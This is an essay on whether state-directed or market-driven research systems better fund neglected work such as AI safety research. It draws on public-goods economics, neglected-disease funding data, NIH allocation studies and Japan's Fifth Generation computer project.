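# Whether centralized or decentralized research systems are better at prioritizing neglected safety work

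## Why some research is neglected, and what centralization means

Research systems differ in who pays and who decides what to study. In a state-directed system, government bodies fund research and set its main goals. In a market-driven system, firms fund research and choose projects by expected profit. Every large economy mixes the two, and universities and charities work alongside both. Scientists were debating the right mix in the 1930s, and economists joined them in the 1950s.

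The choice matters a good deal for neglected research, meaning work that gets much less money or talent than its expected benefit to everyone would justify. AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, is a plausible example. Capability research, by contrast, aims to make those systems able to do more. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model and why it produces a given output, is another candidate for neglect. Economic theory explains fairly clearly why firms would neglect such work. It is much less clear on whether a government would do better, partly because the word "centralization" can mean several things.

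### Public goods and spillovers

A public good, such as street lighting, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to withhold from people who have not paid. Knowledge comes close to being a public good because any number of engineers can use the same result at once, and patents and secrecy keep only some of them out. A spillover is the benefit of research that goes to people or firms that did not pay for it. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes the common industrial case, in which one firm improves a product or process and other firms "free-ride" on the discovery.

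Suppose a safety result costs 20 to produce and is worth 10 to each of ten firms, or 100 in all. No firm will spend 20 to gain 10, so nobody produces the result, although the ten firms together would be 80 better off with it. A funder acting for all ten would pay for it. The firms could also split the cost at 2 each, for a net gain of 8 apiece, but every firm has a reason to refuse, because it gets the full 10 for nothing if the other nine go ahead.

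Whether the research gets funded in this example depends largely on the number of firms. If the same 100 were spread over four firms, each would gain 25, so any one of them would pay the whole 20 if it thought nobody else would. A concentrated industry can therefore fund research that a fragmented one leaves undone. Concentration stops helping once most of the benefit falls outside the industry. If firms capture only 15 of the 100 and the public gets the rest, even a monopolist would turn the project down.

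Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) gave the argument its standard form while both had ties to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow treated invention as the production of information and gave three reasons why a competitive market would spend too little on it.

The first reason firms neglect some research is risk. Research may fail, and a firm cannot insure itself against failure, because a researcher with full insurance has little reason to succeed. Large corporations get around this in part by running many small projects at once. The second reason is that the inventor can collect only a fraction of what the result is worth. Arrow's example is a metal that turns out to resist high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that property benefits from the discovery, and so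 does the next inventor who thinks of testing chemically related metals, but no patent law could enable the inventor to trace and charge them all. The third reason is that information costs almost nothing to reuse. The ideal price for an existing result is therefore zero, but then nobody has a commercial motive to produce it. A patent restores the motive by restricting use of the result, so the better it works for the inventor, the less everyone else uses the invention.

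Selling the information outright is also difficult, because buyers cannot judge its value before seeing it and have no need to pay once they have seen it.

All of this affects basic research most, since its output is used mainly in other research. Its eventual value is more uncertain, and it is harder to charge later researchers for it than to charge manufacturers. Arrow concluded that the more basic the research, the greater the underinvestment, and that the government or some other body that doesn't need to make a profit would have to pay. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, recalls a related point from the 1959 paper, that universities and public laboratories are generally better places for basic research than company laboratories because they are more used to making their findings fully public.

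The biomedical scientist Terence Kealey disputes this conclusion and has argued against government funding of science. Nelson replied in *A Science Funding Contrarian*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that public research produced enormous payoffs in US agriculture, and that drug companies rely heavily on publicly funded knowledge even though they spend private money. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) grants that the theoretical objections to public support are serious, but finds that the evidence still favors the general presumption that markets alone would spend too little on research.

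I find the more telling criticism in Nelson's own second thoughts.

By 2006 Nelson thought it unhelpful to justify public research only by saying that markets do research badly, since that doesn't explain what the alternatives do well. Arrow had also seen part of this problem. When a government funds research, someone still has to decide how much to spend and on which projects, and Arrow cited a RAND colleague, Charles Hitch, for the view that governments lean against risky inventions and toward "an excessive centralization".

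### One gatekeeper or several

The funder in the example above knew that the safety result was worth 100, but real funders have to estimate a project's value from a proposal. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organizing people who judge projects, all of whom make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy any one of several decision-makers can approve it.

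Suppose two reviewers each independently approve a good but unfamiliar project with probability 0.4 and a bad one with probability 0.2. If both must approve, a good project passes with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If one approval is enough, it fails only when both reject it, so it passes with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. For a bad project, the corresponding probabilities are 4% and 36%.

| Arrangement | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded |
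|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40% | 20% |
| Two reviewers, both must agree | 16% | 4% |
| Two independent reviewers, either suffices | 64% | 36% |
| Two reviewers who always judge alike | 40% | 20% |

The polyarchy funds four times as many good projects as the hierarchy and nine times as many bad ones. Whether it does better overall depends on how much good projects gain and bad ones lose. If a good project has the net gain of 80 from the earlier safety example and a bad one wastes its 20, the polyarchy comes out ahead as long as more than one proposal in seven is good. If a bad project also did damage, for a total loss of 200, more than five in eight would have to be good. Many independent funders suit work where the possible gain is large and the possible loss is small, which describes a lot of early research, though perhaps not research that could itself cause harm.

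The last row of the table matters most for neglected work. A second reviewer helps only if they sometimes disagree with the first. If both trained in the same departments and share the same blind spot, they reject the same projects, and two funders do no better than one. Partial overlap reduces the gain. If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer half the time, the "either suffices" rule funds 52% of good projects instead of 64%. When every funder regards a whole subject as unsound, adding funders who share that view doesn't help it.

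Committees are a third possibility. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz observed that enough reviewers, suitably arranged, can reach nearly perfect decisions if their judgments are better than random, but the obstacle is cost. The results also depend heavily on how many approvals a project needs. If 100 independent reviewers with the probabilities above assess an unfamiliar project, and it is funded when more than 30 approve, more than 97% of good projects pass and fewer than 1% of bad ones do. If a simple majority is required instead, fewer than 2% of good projects pass. A panel that insists on broad agreement is therefore bad at finding unfamiliar work, even if it has many experts. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz treated both the level of consensus and the size of the committee as things to optimize.

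### Bernal's plan and Polanyi's republic

The older argument over planning was about science as a whole. J. D. Bernal, a British physicist and Marxist, argued for directing it. In *The Social Function of Science*, Bernal (1938) blamed outdated political and economic systems for hunger and much disease, and suggested that other evils that seemed beyond remedy might be solved by a serious and well-funded scientific effort. He considered "the starving of research of potential human value" one step removed from starving people. He was in effect complaining about neglected research, two decades before Nelson and Arrow explained how such neglect arises.

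Bernal wanted conscious control of social life through science, but did not picture scientists taking orders. In the laboratory, he wrote, "Not orders, but advice, determine action." A 1949 review in The Spectator summarized his position as being that research should be planned centrally to some degree, but democratically. The 1938 essay gives little detail on how this would work, with no procedure for choosing between two neglected subjects and no account of what happens when the planners choose wrongly.

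Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, spent much of his career opposing such plans. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, traces his opposition in part to a 1935 conversation with the Soviet politician Nikolai Bukharin, who argued that science ultimately exists to serve practical and economic needs. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) responded by comparing science to a group assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. The group can finish quickly if the helpers work in sight of each other, so that each piece one of them fits shows the others what has become possible. If a single authority directs them, the group becomes only as effective as that person. Scientists coordinate in the same way as the helpers, by reading each other's published results. Polanyi considered a market a special case of this mutual adjustment, in which prices carry the information.

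Polanyi also thought that nobody could steer science toward useful ends, because nobody could foresee its uses. On a BBC program in January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked what technical applications the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of one, though the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

Polanyi's best evidence concerns neglected subjects. In the summer of 1945 the University Grants Committee, which distributed state money to British universities, worried that appointments followed fashion and that important subjects were being neglected. In a memorandum signed by the physicist Sir Charles Darwin, it asked the Royal Society to list subjects that deserved preference. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. Darwin called the committees' reports "rather disappointing". A year after the work began, the Society sent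 the universities a letter with seven recommendations for new schools of research, but the letter seems to have had almost no effect. One recommendation was for a strong school of analytic chemistry, and Polanyi, then professor of physical chemistry at Manchester, never heard of it through the university.

Polanyi took this as proof that a central authority cannot improve on the spontaneous growth of science. One episode, told by a participant who had opposed the exercise from the beginning, is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The Royal Society could only make recommendations, and the disappointing lists came from the same distinguished scientists whose judgment Polanyi trusted to run the system without such lists.

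In Polanyi's account, scientists judge work by its plausibility, scientific value and originality, not by its benefit to the public. So a subject that matters enormously to outsiders but bores most scientists could stay neglected without anyone making a mistake by Polanyi's standards. Polanyi also explained that standards stay uniform across science because each specialist can judge neighboring fields, and these overlapping judgments form a single scientific opinion. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, this makes reviewers likely to judge alike. Polanyi admitted that this opinion sometimes suppresses original work for a time, but accepted that risk to keep out cranks.

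Arrow took a position between the two. Nobody can rank the options well at the start of an uncertain line of research, so it is better to begin with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as results come in. That variety requires many decision-makers. But each decision to continue or drop a study should use what all the projects have learned, which requires results to be shared openly, and competing firms have good reasons to keep theirs private.

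### Three senses of centralization

"Centralization" can mean that there are few sources of money, that the funder chooses the topics (top-down) instead of researchers proposing them (bottom-up), or that there are few independent decision-makers. A system can have one of these features without the others, though people often speak as though the three go together.

The US federal government is one source of money, but it spends its research budget through the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy, NASA and other agencies, each with its own staff and priorities. A market can consist of three dominant firms. If five agencies and three firms all decide independently, and any one of them can fund a project alone, the earlier probabilities imply that at least one agency approves the good but unfamiliar project 92% of the time, and at least one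 firm does so 78% of the time. The state is less centralized than the market in this example because it has more independent funders. The firms would also have to expect a profit, which rules out many projects before anyone judges their quality. However, agencies that answer to the same minister may be formally separate without making independent decisions.

Polanyi explicitly separated the first sense from the others. He held that it did not matter whether the money came from public or private sources, or from few or many benefactors, so long as scientific opinion guided each grant. Hitch, in a comment printed with Arrow's paper, described how much centralization in the third sense can change even with a single buyer. Before the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps would announce in general terms what kind of aircraft it wanted. Any company could build prototypes at its own expense, the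 Air Corps flew them against each other, and the winner got a production contract. By the time Hitch was writing, the Air Force usually chose a winner from drawings and then paid that company's costs. It tended to favor optimistic proposals, and competition ended once it had chosen. Military officials set the goal under both systems, but the later one usually left a single design in development. The reason given was expense, since a new vehicle cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop. Expense is a real constraint on any research that needs very large machines.

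### Which safety work customers pay for

The case for outside funding is much stronger for some AI safety research than for the rest. Ordinary reliability is partly a private good, because customers notice when a chatbot invents facts or writes broken code, and a company that fixes the problem can win their business. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that public benchmarks and reviewers already document such failures, although business customers find it harder to foresee what a widely deployed system will do. Companies have also put great effort into refining reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.

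Even here, the company that pays for safety work does not capture all of the benefit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancellations. The agencies bear the damage to their reputations, and competition generally pushes them to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The provider's safety training helps every agency at once, but the provider may spend too little on it because its access fees do not capture the training's full value. This result is theoretical and covers everyday errors, not catastrophic risks.

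Companies have less market incentive to pay for safety work when the harm falls on people other than their customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this incentive is also weaker when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many harms fall on third parties. The victims of fake intimate images, for example, are usually not customers of the company whose model produced them. Research that lowers the chance of a catastrophe is even closer to a public good, because it protects people whether or not they paid for it and whichever company's product they use. Models of AI companies racing each other suggest that competition is another reason for neglect.

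Trout expects the worst shortfall in exploratory work, such as the search for AI systems that are safe by design, because it combines large upfront costs with large spillovers. Trout argues for compulsory insurance and works for a company that insures AI risks, so that proposal deserves more caution than the explanation of the shortfall. In one of Trout's historical cases, firms did supply a public good themselves. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators realized that a disaster at any plant would damage them all, and they set up a shared institute to inspect plants and conduct research. They did this after an accident, though, and under a federal regulator that could revoke their licenses.

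Interpretability research can have both private and public benefits. A developer who can see why a model fails can fix its product, which is a private benefit. A general method for interpreting AI models would help every developer, as well as regulators and the public, if its discoverer published it. Keeping the method secret wouldn't make it any less useful to the others, but it would prevent them from using it, which is the waste Arrow described.

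The label "safety" does not reliably show what a funder is paying for. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, defines safety research as work that makes models less likely to cause harm, and notes that it competes with capability research and paying customers for the same chips. Gan adds that safety and capability research are hard to tell apart and that legitimate safety work can advance capability. A company may report a large safety budget but spend most of it on work its customers would have paid for anyway.

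### Four tests

Four questions make it possible to compare research systems as different as a ministry and a charity.

1. Did the system fund work that firms would not? Public money that pays for research with a ready commercial return has not corrected the failure that Nelson and Arrow described.

2. Was that work neglected elsewhere? A subject can be unprofitable and still have plenty of support from other governments or from foundations. A new funder can also cause crowding out, in which others spend less on a subject because one funder spends more, so that the total hardly grows. Disease research is the best-measured case, since one can set spending against deaths and illness; for AI safety nobody has an equally good yardstick.

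3. Did funding change when the evidence did? Starting many lines of research helps only if somebody stops the failures and moves money to the successes. Both a ministry with a fixed plan and a firm committed to one product can fail on this point.

4. Were the results open to others? Research that stays inside one company or one country may repay its funder handsomely, but most of the people who could have used it go without.

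## Research on neglected diseases

Neglected diseases mostly affect people in poor countries, who cannot pay enough for a new medicine to cover the cost of developing it. One is sleeping sickness, a parasitic infection that is spread by tsetse flies and kills almost everyone who goes untreated. In the late 1990s, doctors were still treating it with melarsoprol, which contains arsenic and killed about 5% of the people who received it (Anderson, 2026, *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*). The maker of a safer drug had stopped producing it in 1995 because it was unprofitable.

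A single dose of acoziborole tablets now cures sleeping sickness. The Democratic Republic of the Congo registered the new drug in June 2026. The pharmaceutical company Sanofi developed it with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), one of about a dozen nonprofit partnerships that use government and foundation grants to develop medicines that companies have no commercial reason to fund.

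### Who pays

Impact Global Health, a nonprofit research group, tracks funding for neglected disease research through G-FINDER, a yearly survey of funders and developers. The survey counts a disease as neglected only if developing countries need new treatments for it and the commercial market is too small to attract enough private research. Almost all the funding in the survey therefore goes to work that firms would not fund.

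Global funding for neglected disease research was $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below its 2018 peak, according to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025). Governments provided 63%, their lowest share on record. Philanthropies gave $929 million, or about 22%. *Smart Decisions* attributes 83% of this to the Gates Foundation, which is more than a sixth of all funding. Companies provided most of the remaining 15% or so. Funding fell by nearly another $97 million in 2024, the third yearly fall in a row, according to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026).

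These sums are far below what governments have agreed is necessary. At a United Nations meeting in September 2023, countries set a target of $5 billion a year for tuberculosis research alone. Spending that year was $806 million, according to TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025).

Most of the money also comes from very few sources. Kyle, Ridley and Zhang (2018), in *Strategic Interaction among Governments in the Provision of a Global Public Good*, used G-FINDER data on 15 infectious and parasitic diseases from 2007 to 2014. Excluding companies, the US government provided 59% of the funding, the Gates Foundation 20%, and the UK, the next largest government funder, less than 5%. The dataset lists 398 funders, so there were many independent decision-makers, but two of them provided nearly four-fifths of this funding. The development news outlet Devex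 was already reporting warnings about reliance on two donors when the tenth G-FINDER survey came out.

A field that depends on one large donor, as AI safety research does, is vulnerable when that donor changes its plans. The Gates Foundation is by far the largest backer of the nonprofit drug partnerships, and it cut its grants to them by nearly a quarter in 2024. The UK raised its contribution by 55% the same year, but from only $40 million. DNDi cut its research spending by 23% in 2025. At the World Health Summit in Berlin in 2026, Veronika von Messling, a senior German research official, called the partnerships "an amazingly good deal" but warned them that funders could no longer guarantee their survival, Anderson reports.

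The US cuts of 2025 and 2026 affected the larger of the two main funding sources. The best-known change was the end of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). KFF's *Breaking Down the U.S. Global Health Budget by Program Area* explains that USAID's former health funding went to the State Department in fiscal 2026. But USAID supplied only about 4% of the research funding in Kyle and colleagues' data, compared with 50% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US agency for medical research, so cuts at the NIH matter far more.

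It is still unclear how much funding neglected-disease research has lost overall. Our World in Data's *Funding for technology* (2026) dates the newest G-FINDER data to November 2025, but they end with 2024, before the cuts. If the US government still provides about half of the world's funding, a 20% cut in its spending would reduce the total by about 10%, before any change in other funders' spending. Other governments could not fill a gap of that size. Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026) reports that the largest drop in health aid in 2026 came from the UK.

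### Comparing spending with need

Health statisticians measure the harm a disease does in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is the equivalent of one healthy year lost to disability or early death. For each death, statisticians count the years a person of that age could still have expected to live. They then add the years people spent living with the disease, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1 for how disabling it is. If a disease kills one person who could have expected 30 more years, and leaves another with a disability weighted at 0.2 for 10 years, the total is 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 32 DALYs.

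Dividing a disease's research funding by the DALYs it causes gives a rough measure of how well funded it is relative to its burden. The figures below use the spending and global burden that Kyle and colleagues list for each disease, and they count only funding from governments and nonprofits.

| Disease | Burden (million DALYs a year) | Research funding ($ million a year) | Dollars per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
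| HIV/AIDS | 101.6 | 1,124 | 11 |
| Malaria | 78.2 | 458 | 6 |
| Tuberculosis | 60.3 | 410 | 7 |
| Meningitis | 41.7 | 41 | 1 |
| Hookworm | 3.5 | 9 | 3 |
| Dengue | 1.0 | 83 | 82 |
| Leprosy | 0.2 | 10 | 46 |

Dengue received more than 80 times as much research funding per DALY as meningitis. This gap deserves a closer look, but it doesn't prove that funders made a mistake. DALYs measure the size of a problem, but funders also need to know what additional research would achieve. If a disease already has a good vaccine, getting it to people may matter more than further research. Impact Global Health considers the recent fall in funding for meningitis and pneumonia vaccines a smart shift, because new products had already succeeded. A disease with a small burden may also need a minimum amount of research to make any progress.

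The result also depends on whose DALYs count. People worldwide lose about 200 times as many healthy years to HIV as people in the United States do. A funder that spends heavily on HIV therefore looks wasteful if it is accountable only to Americans, but fairly reasonable if it is accountable to everyone.

### Whether the NIH follows need

Members of Congress complained in the mid-1990s that NIH spending did not reflect the burden of disease. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and Dorsey, 2011) describes a 1999 study that compared funding with burden for 29 common conditions. The number of people with a disease was unrelated to its funding. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) were the best single predictor of funding, but they explained only 39% of the variation.

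*Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) compared NIH funding with the US burden of disease for 46 diseases. Burden in 2019 explained 29% of the variation in that year's funding, while funding in 2008 explained 88%. Adding burden to a model that included 2008 funding improved it very little. Changes in a disease's burden were also almost uncorrelated with changes in its funding (0.08).

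The 88% figure is less troubling than it sounds because the 46 budgets in 2008 ranged from $9 million for eating disorders to almost $3.8 billion for HIV/AIDS, so a large program could shrink considerably and still be large. Leukemia funding, for example, more than tripled after adjusting for inflation, and funding for multiple sclerosis fell by half.

The near-zero correlation between changes in burden and changes in funding is harder to justify, although the NIH had few big shifts to respond to. Only seven of the diseases had their share of the US burden change by more than a fifth. For six of those seven, funding moved in the same direction as the burden, usually by less, which suggests that the NIH was slow to respond rather than indifferent. For example, the share of DALYs from drug use disorders rose 58% and funding rose 25%, while the share from HIV/AIDS fell 40% and funding fell 19%.

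Ballreich and colleagues plausibly suggest that funding shifts slowly because NIH staff and university researchers have invested their careers in particular diseases and argue for keeping the money where it is. They also question the usual defense that the NIH follows scientific opportunity as well as disease burden, because they doubt that the best opportunities would stay in the same diseases for 11 years, let alone for the 23 years covered by a smaller comparison of 29 diseases.

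The large exception is Alzheimer's disease and other dementias. NIH funding for them rose from $530 million to about $2.4 billion, or 352%, while their share of the disease burden rose 4%. Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding*, call this a deliberate political act, since the government ordered a targeted increase in 2016. So a state-directed system can move quickly when politicians choose the subject. The rapid increase also strained NIH staff and led some researchers to mention Alzheimer's in grant proposals that had little to do with it. Researchers could likewise add the word "safety" to unrelated proposals if a government suddenly set aside a large sum for AI safety.

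Carter and Gevorkian are more critical of the NIH than Ballreich and colleagues. Across 26 diseases, excluding HIV/AIDS, they found that DALYs explained 13% of the variation in funding in an average year and only 5% in the worst year. Much of the disagreement probably comes from their methods. Ballreich and colleagues used logarithms, which keep a few huge programs from dominating the result, while Carter and Gevorkian compared plain percentages.

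Both studies use the American burden of disease, so they are a poor guide to neglect elsewhere. NIH funding for tuberculosis rose 167% between 2008 and 2019, while the disease's share of the US burden fell 11%. Tuberculosis takes around 60 million healthy years of life worldwide each year and has few profitable customers, so this increase is close to what one would want from a public funder, even though it was a mistake by the studies' standard.

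Georgia Tech's *Study Reveals Risk of Widening Divide in Global Health Research* (2025) reports that the worldwide gap between research and disease burden narrowed significantly from 1999 to 2021. This happened because infectious diseases declined, so the world's health problems came to resemble what scientists were already studying. Research priorities hardly changed. According to Scimex's *The gap between research and burden of disease to widen*, the same team linked 8.6 million publications to burden data and projected that the gap would widen by a third over the next two decades, and probably faster with US funding cuts.

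*Medical research responds better to disease burden and health shocks* reports a more favorable result across 204 countries and territories. From 1990 to 2021, the responsiveness of research to each country's own disease burden more than doubled. The two findings may be compatible, since countries can become better at studying their own diseases while the illnesses of places with little research money stay neglected. Philanthropy mattered most in poorer countries, where the estimated growth in responsiveness would have been nearly 40% smaller without the research it funded.

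### Public and corporate priorities

The NIH is slow, but it might still do better than companies. In *Healthcare Innovation Across the Racial Divide*, Cabral, Gardenghi and colleagues (2025) compared the two for 96 diseases in the United States between 2000 and 2019. They measured public effort by NIH funding. Companies don't disclose research spending by disease, so they counted company-sponsored clinical trials instead. They estimated how each measure varied with the number of deaths, medical spending on the disease (a proxy for revenue), and the number of scientific papers (a proxy for scientific opportunity).

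The NIH and companies both put more effort into deadlier diseases. A 1% increase in deaths was associated with 0.25% more NIH funding and 0.16% more company trials. Only the companies' effort also rose with revenue, as the theory of market-driven research predicts.

Companies also ran fewer trials on diseases that disproportionately kill Black Americans, even after Cabral and colleagues adjusted for deaths, revenue and scientific opportunity. A one-unit rise in the ratio of Black to White death rates was associated with 20% fewer company trials and 21% more NIH funding. In dollars, the extra NIH funding made up for only about 10% of the shortfall. But NIH research tends to attract later company trials. When the researchers included an estimate of those trials, the extra funding replaced about 80% of the missing ones, though this figure depends heavily on the estimate. The data also can't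 show whether the NIH was deliberately filling the gap.

Public and corporate research look much more alike in broader comparisons. Leiden Madtrics' *Why are global health needs unmet by research efforts?* reports on an analysis that divided each disease type's share of publications by its share of DALYs. The pattern for large pharmaceutical companies closely matched the pattern for research as a whole. Broad categories can hide differences, because a company and a ministry may both work on "infectious diseases" but choose different ones. Still, the resemblance is evidence against expecting public money to correct the market automatically.

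Some diseases are neglected partly because high-income countries produce 79% of the research, and research tends to follow national priorities. People with diseases of the poor often can neither pay for treatment nor vote in the countries that do the research, so companies neglect these diseases and governments may too.

### How much other funders pull back

Public money can fail the second test, that the work is neglected elsewhere, if it only replaces money that others would have spent. This crowding out is hard to measure because funders react to the same events. A promising discovery might lead both the US and France to spend more on malaria, even if France would have spent still more without the American money. In Kyle and colleagues' raw data, a 10% rise in US funding for a disease coincided with a rise of about 1% in funding from government agencies elsewhere.

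The study used the membership of the US congressional appropriations committees, which set the NIH budget, because it affects US spending but gives other countries no separate reason to change theirs. A member whose state has many research universities has a reason to argue for more NIH money, while French officials have no reason to care who sits on the committees except for the effect on US spending.

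1. They took the 115 US universities with the highest research activity and counted how many were in each committee member's home state. The average was about 3.7 per member, and it shifted slightly as the membership changed.

2. They used this average, along with disease burden, scientific publications and national income, to predict US funding for each disease two years later. More research universities per member did predict more US funding.

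3. They compared other funders' spending with the predicted US funding of the year before, instead of with actual US funding. This was meant to leave out shared causes such as new discoveries.

The relationship was now reversed, with a 10% increase in US funding for a disease going with a fall of about 3% in funding by other government agencies, or about 2% when the calculation included foundations. Since the US provided roughly half of the total, Kyle and colleagues concluded that an extra US dollar adds 70 to 80 cents to worldwide funding for research on a disease.

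Other funders rarely started or stopped funding a disease in response to US spending. They mostly spent a little more or less on diseases they already funded, and they reacted most to US spending on diseases common in their own countries.

Kyle and colleagues could not tell whether the fall of 20 to 30 cents reflected free riding or sensible reallocation. Other countries could be free riding because NIH rules require grant recipients to make their papers freely available, so anyone can use the results without paying. But Brazil's spending could also fit reallocation. It spent about $0.8 million a year on HIV research and $7 million on dengue, even though HIV caused roughly 200 times as many lost healthy years there. With the US spending $840 million a year on HIV, Brazil may have put its money where it would make more difference. A program officer at the Burroughs Wellcome Fund, a US foundation,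 told the researchers that the fund avoids areas the federal government is funding, and that it closed its own program on turning discoveries into treatments when the NIH started one. Crowding out does little harm if the money goes to another neglected subject.

The estimate is less certain than its tens of thousands of observations suggest. The committee measure has one value a year for all 15 diseases, so there are only eight values. Anything else that changed government budgets over the same years, such as the 2008 financial crisis, could distort the result. When the researchers allowed other funders two years to react instead of one, the effect shrank to about 0.6% for a 10% change and was no longer statistically significant. The conversion to dollars also assumes that the few large funders behave like the many small ones that make up most of the data. It seems safe to say that crowding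 out was well short of complete, but the figure of 20 to 30 cents is much less certain.

Crowding out is only partial, so when a government starts funding a neglected subject, most of its money adds to the total. But if other funders respond as strongly to cuts as to increases, they would replace only 20 to 30 cents of each dollar the US withdraws, and few would take up a disease they had not funded before. In the earlier example of a 20% US cut, the world total would still fall by 7% to 8%.

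### Research that takes too long to pay off

Companies can avoid useful medical research even when their customers are not poor. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams, 2015) examines whether companies neglect cancer treatments that take a long time to test. Many cancer patients live in rich countries, and cancer drug prices are high.

A company normally patents a drug before testing it in patients, and a patent lasts 20 years from filing. Trials that measure survival finish much sooner in patients with advanced cancer than in those with early cancer. Budish, Roin and Williams cite two prostate cancer trials, one that took 3 years in patients with advanced disease and one that took 18 years in patients with early disease. If each trial began when the company filed its patent, the first drug would have 17 years of protection left and the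 second would have 2. Companies may also care too little about distant profits, which would add to their incentive to develop drugs for advanced cancer.

"Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?" (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) found that companies ran far fewer trials for cancers with long survival times, and very few on prevention. Because those cancers might also involve harder science or lower demand, the researchers looked at slow-moving cancers whose treatments could be tested quickly. In blood cancers, regulators accept changes in blood cells or bone marrow as evidence that a drug works, so companies don't have to wait to see how long patients live. Companies invested more in these cancers than survival times alone would predict. Public funders also favored short projects, but less strongly than companies did.

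Companies have a second reason to neglect AI safety research, besides the spillovers that Nelson and Arrow described. Research on the dangers of systems that do not exist yet may have no commercial value until those systems arrive, and a company under pressure to release its next model has little reason to wait. A quick and reliable test of whether a safety method works would help a great deal. Blood cancer researchers could validate their test by checking that patients with better blood results lived longer, but nobody can yet check whether a good score on an AI safety test predicts fewer catastrophes.

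### Where the comparison with AI safety fails

Disease funders have an advantage over AI safety funders because they can measure the harm. Statisticians estimate how many people have malaria, how many die of it and at what age, and then compare research spending with the result. The National Academies' *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025) repeatedly points out the limits of the data. But the estimates are good enough to show that meningitis received about $1 in research funding per disability-adjusted life year (DALY) while dengue received $82, and that NIH funding tracks its own past levels more closely than it tracks disease burden.

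The risk from future AI has no such record. The largest harms that safety researchers worry about have not happened, and experts disagree widely about their probability. A funder could multiply a guessed probability by a guessed number of deaths, but the result would depend almost entirely on the guesses. Outsiders therefore have no table of burdens to prove that an AI safety funder has misallocated its money. This weakens the third test in particular, because funding cannot follow the evidence if people disagree about what the evidence is.

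New epidemics are a closer parallel to neglected safety work than established diseases are. COVID-19 caused no DALYs in 2018, so a funder that followed current burden would have spent nothing on it. Funding for global health research of all kinds reached $14.3 billion in 2021, largely because of COVID-19, and had fallen to just over $8 billion by 2024, according to PATH. Ebola research funding followed a similar course, rising substantially when the outbreak in West Africa peaked in 2014 and 2015. Both governments and companies can find large sums once people are dying in visible numbers, but research meant to prevent a first catastrophe needs funding before then.

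## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project

Funding research before the need for it is obvious requires guessing what the future will need. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) made such a guess on a large scale in 1982, when it launched the Fifth Generation computer project, a ten-year program to build computers that would reason with stored knowledge, not just calculate. Japanese computer makers declined to pay for the research, so MITI paid for all of it and eventually gave the software away. By 1992 the engineers had built nearly everything they had promised, but hardly any companies were using it.

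The name refers to generations of computer hardware. The first four used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very large-scale integrated circuits, respectively. The fifth would use the same kind of chip as the fourth, but arranged very differently.

### How MITI chose the goal

MITI's earlier computer projects had mostly helped Japanese companies catch up with foreign ones. By the late 1970s the companies had largely done so, and MITI wanted the next project to contribute something original to the world, even if that was riskier. MITI gave the planning to JIPDEC, a nonprofit computing center it had helped found.

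JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993) describes a committee that met well over 100 times between 1979 and 1981. Its members came from universities, government and company laboratories, and organizations that used computers. They considered supercomputers, large databases, workstations and distributed systems as well as machines for logical inference, and settled on their objectives by the end of 1980. According to *Introduction to the fifth generation*, MITI announced the project at an international conference in October 1981, alongside national projects in supercomputing and robotics.

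The topic was chosen from the top down, but no official chose it alone. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven considered this planning the most valuable part of the whole exercise because it brought Japan's leading experts together and built a consensus among them. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, though, a committee that reaches a consensus is a single decision-maker, regardless of its size.

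In 1982 MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to do the work. Eight companies, including Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Toshiba, lent it researchers at the government's expense. ICOT started with about 50 researchers and had 90 by 1989. JIPDEC gives the budget for each stage:

| Stage | Fiscal years | Aim | Budget (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | Basic technology | 8.3 |
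| Intermediate | 1985–88 | Small and medium-sized subsystems | 21.6 |
| Final | 1989–92 | Complete prototype | 24.3 |

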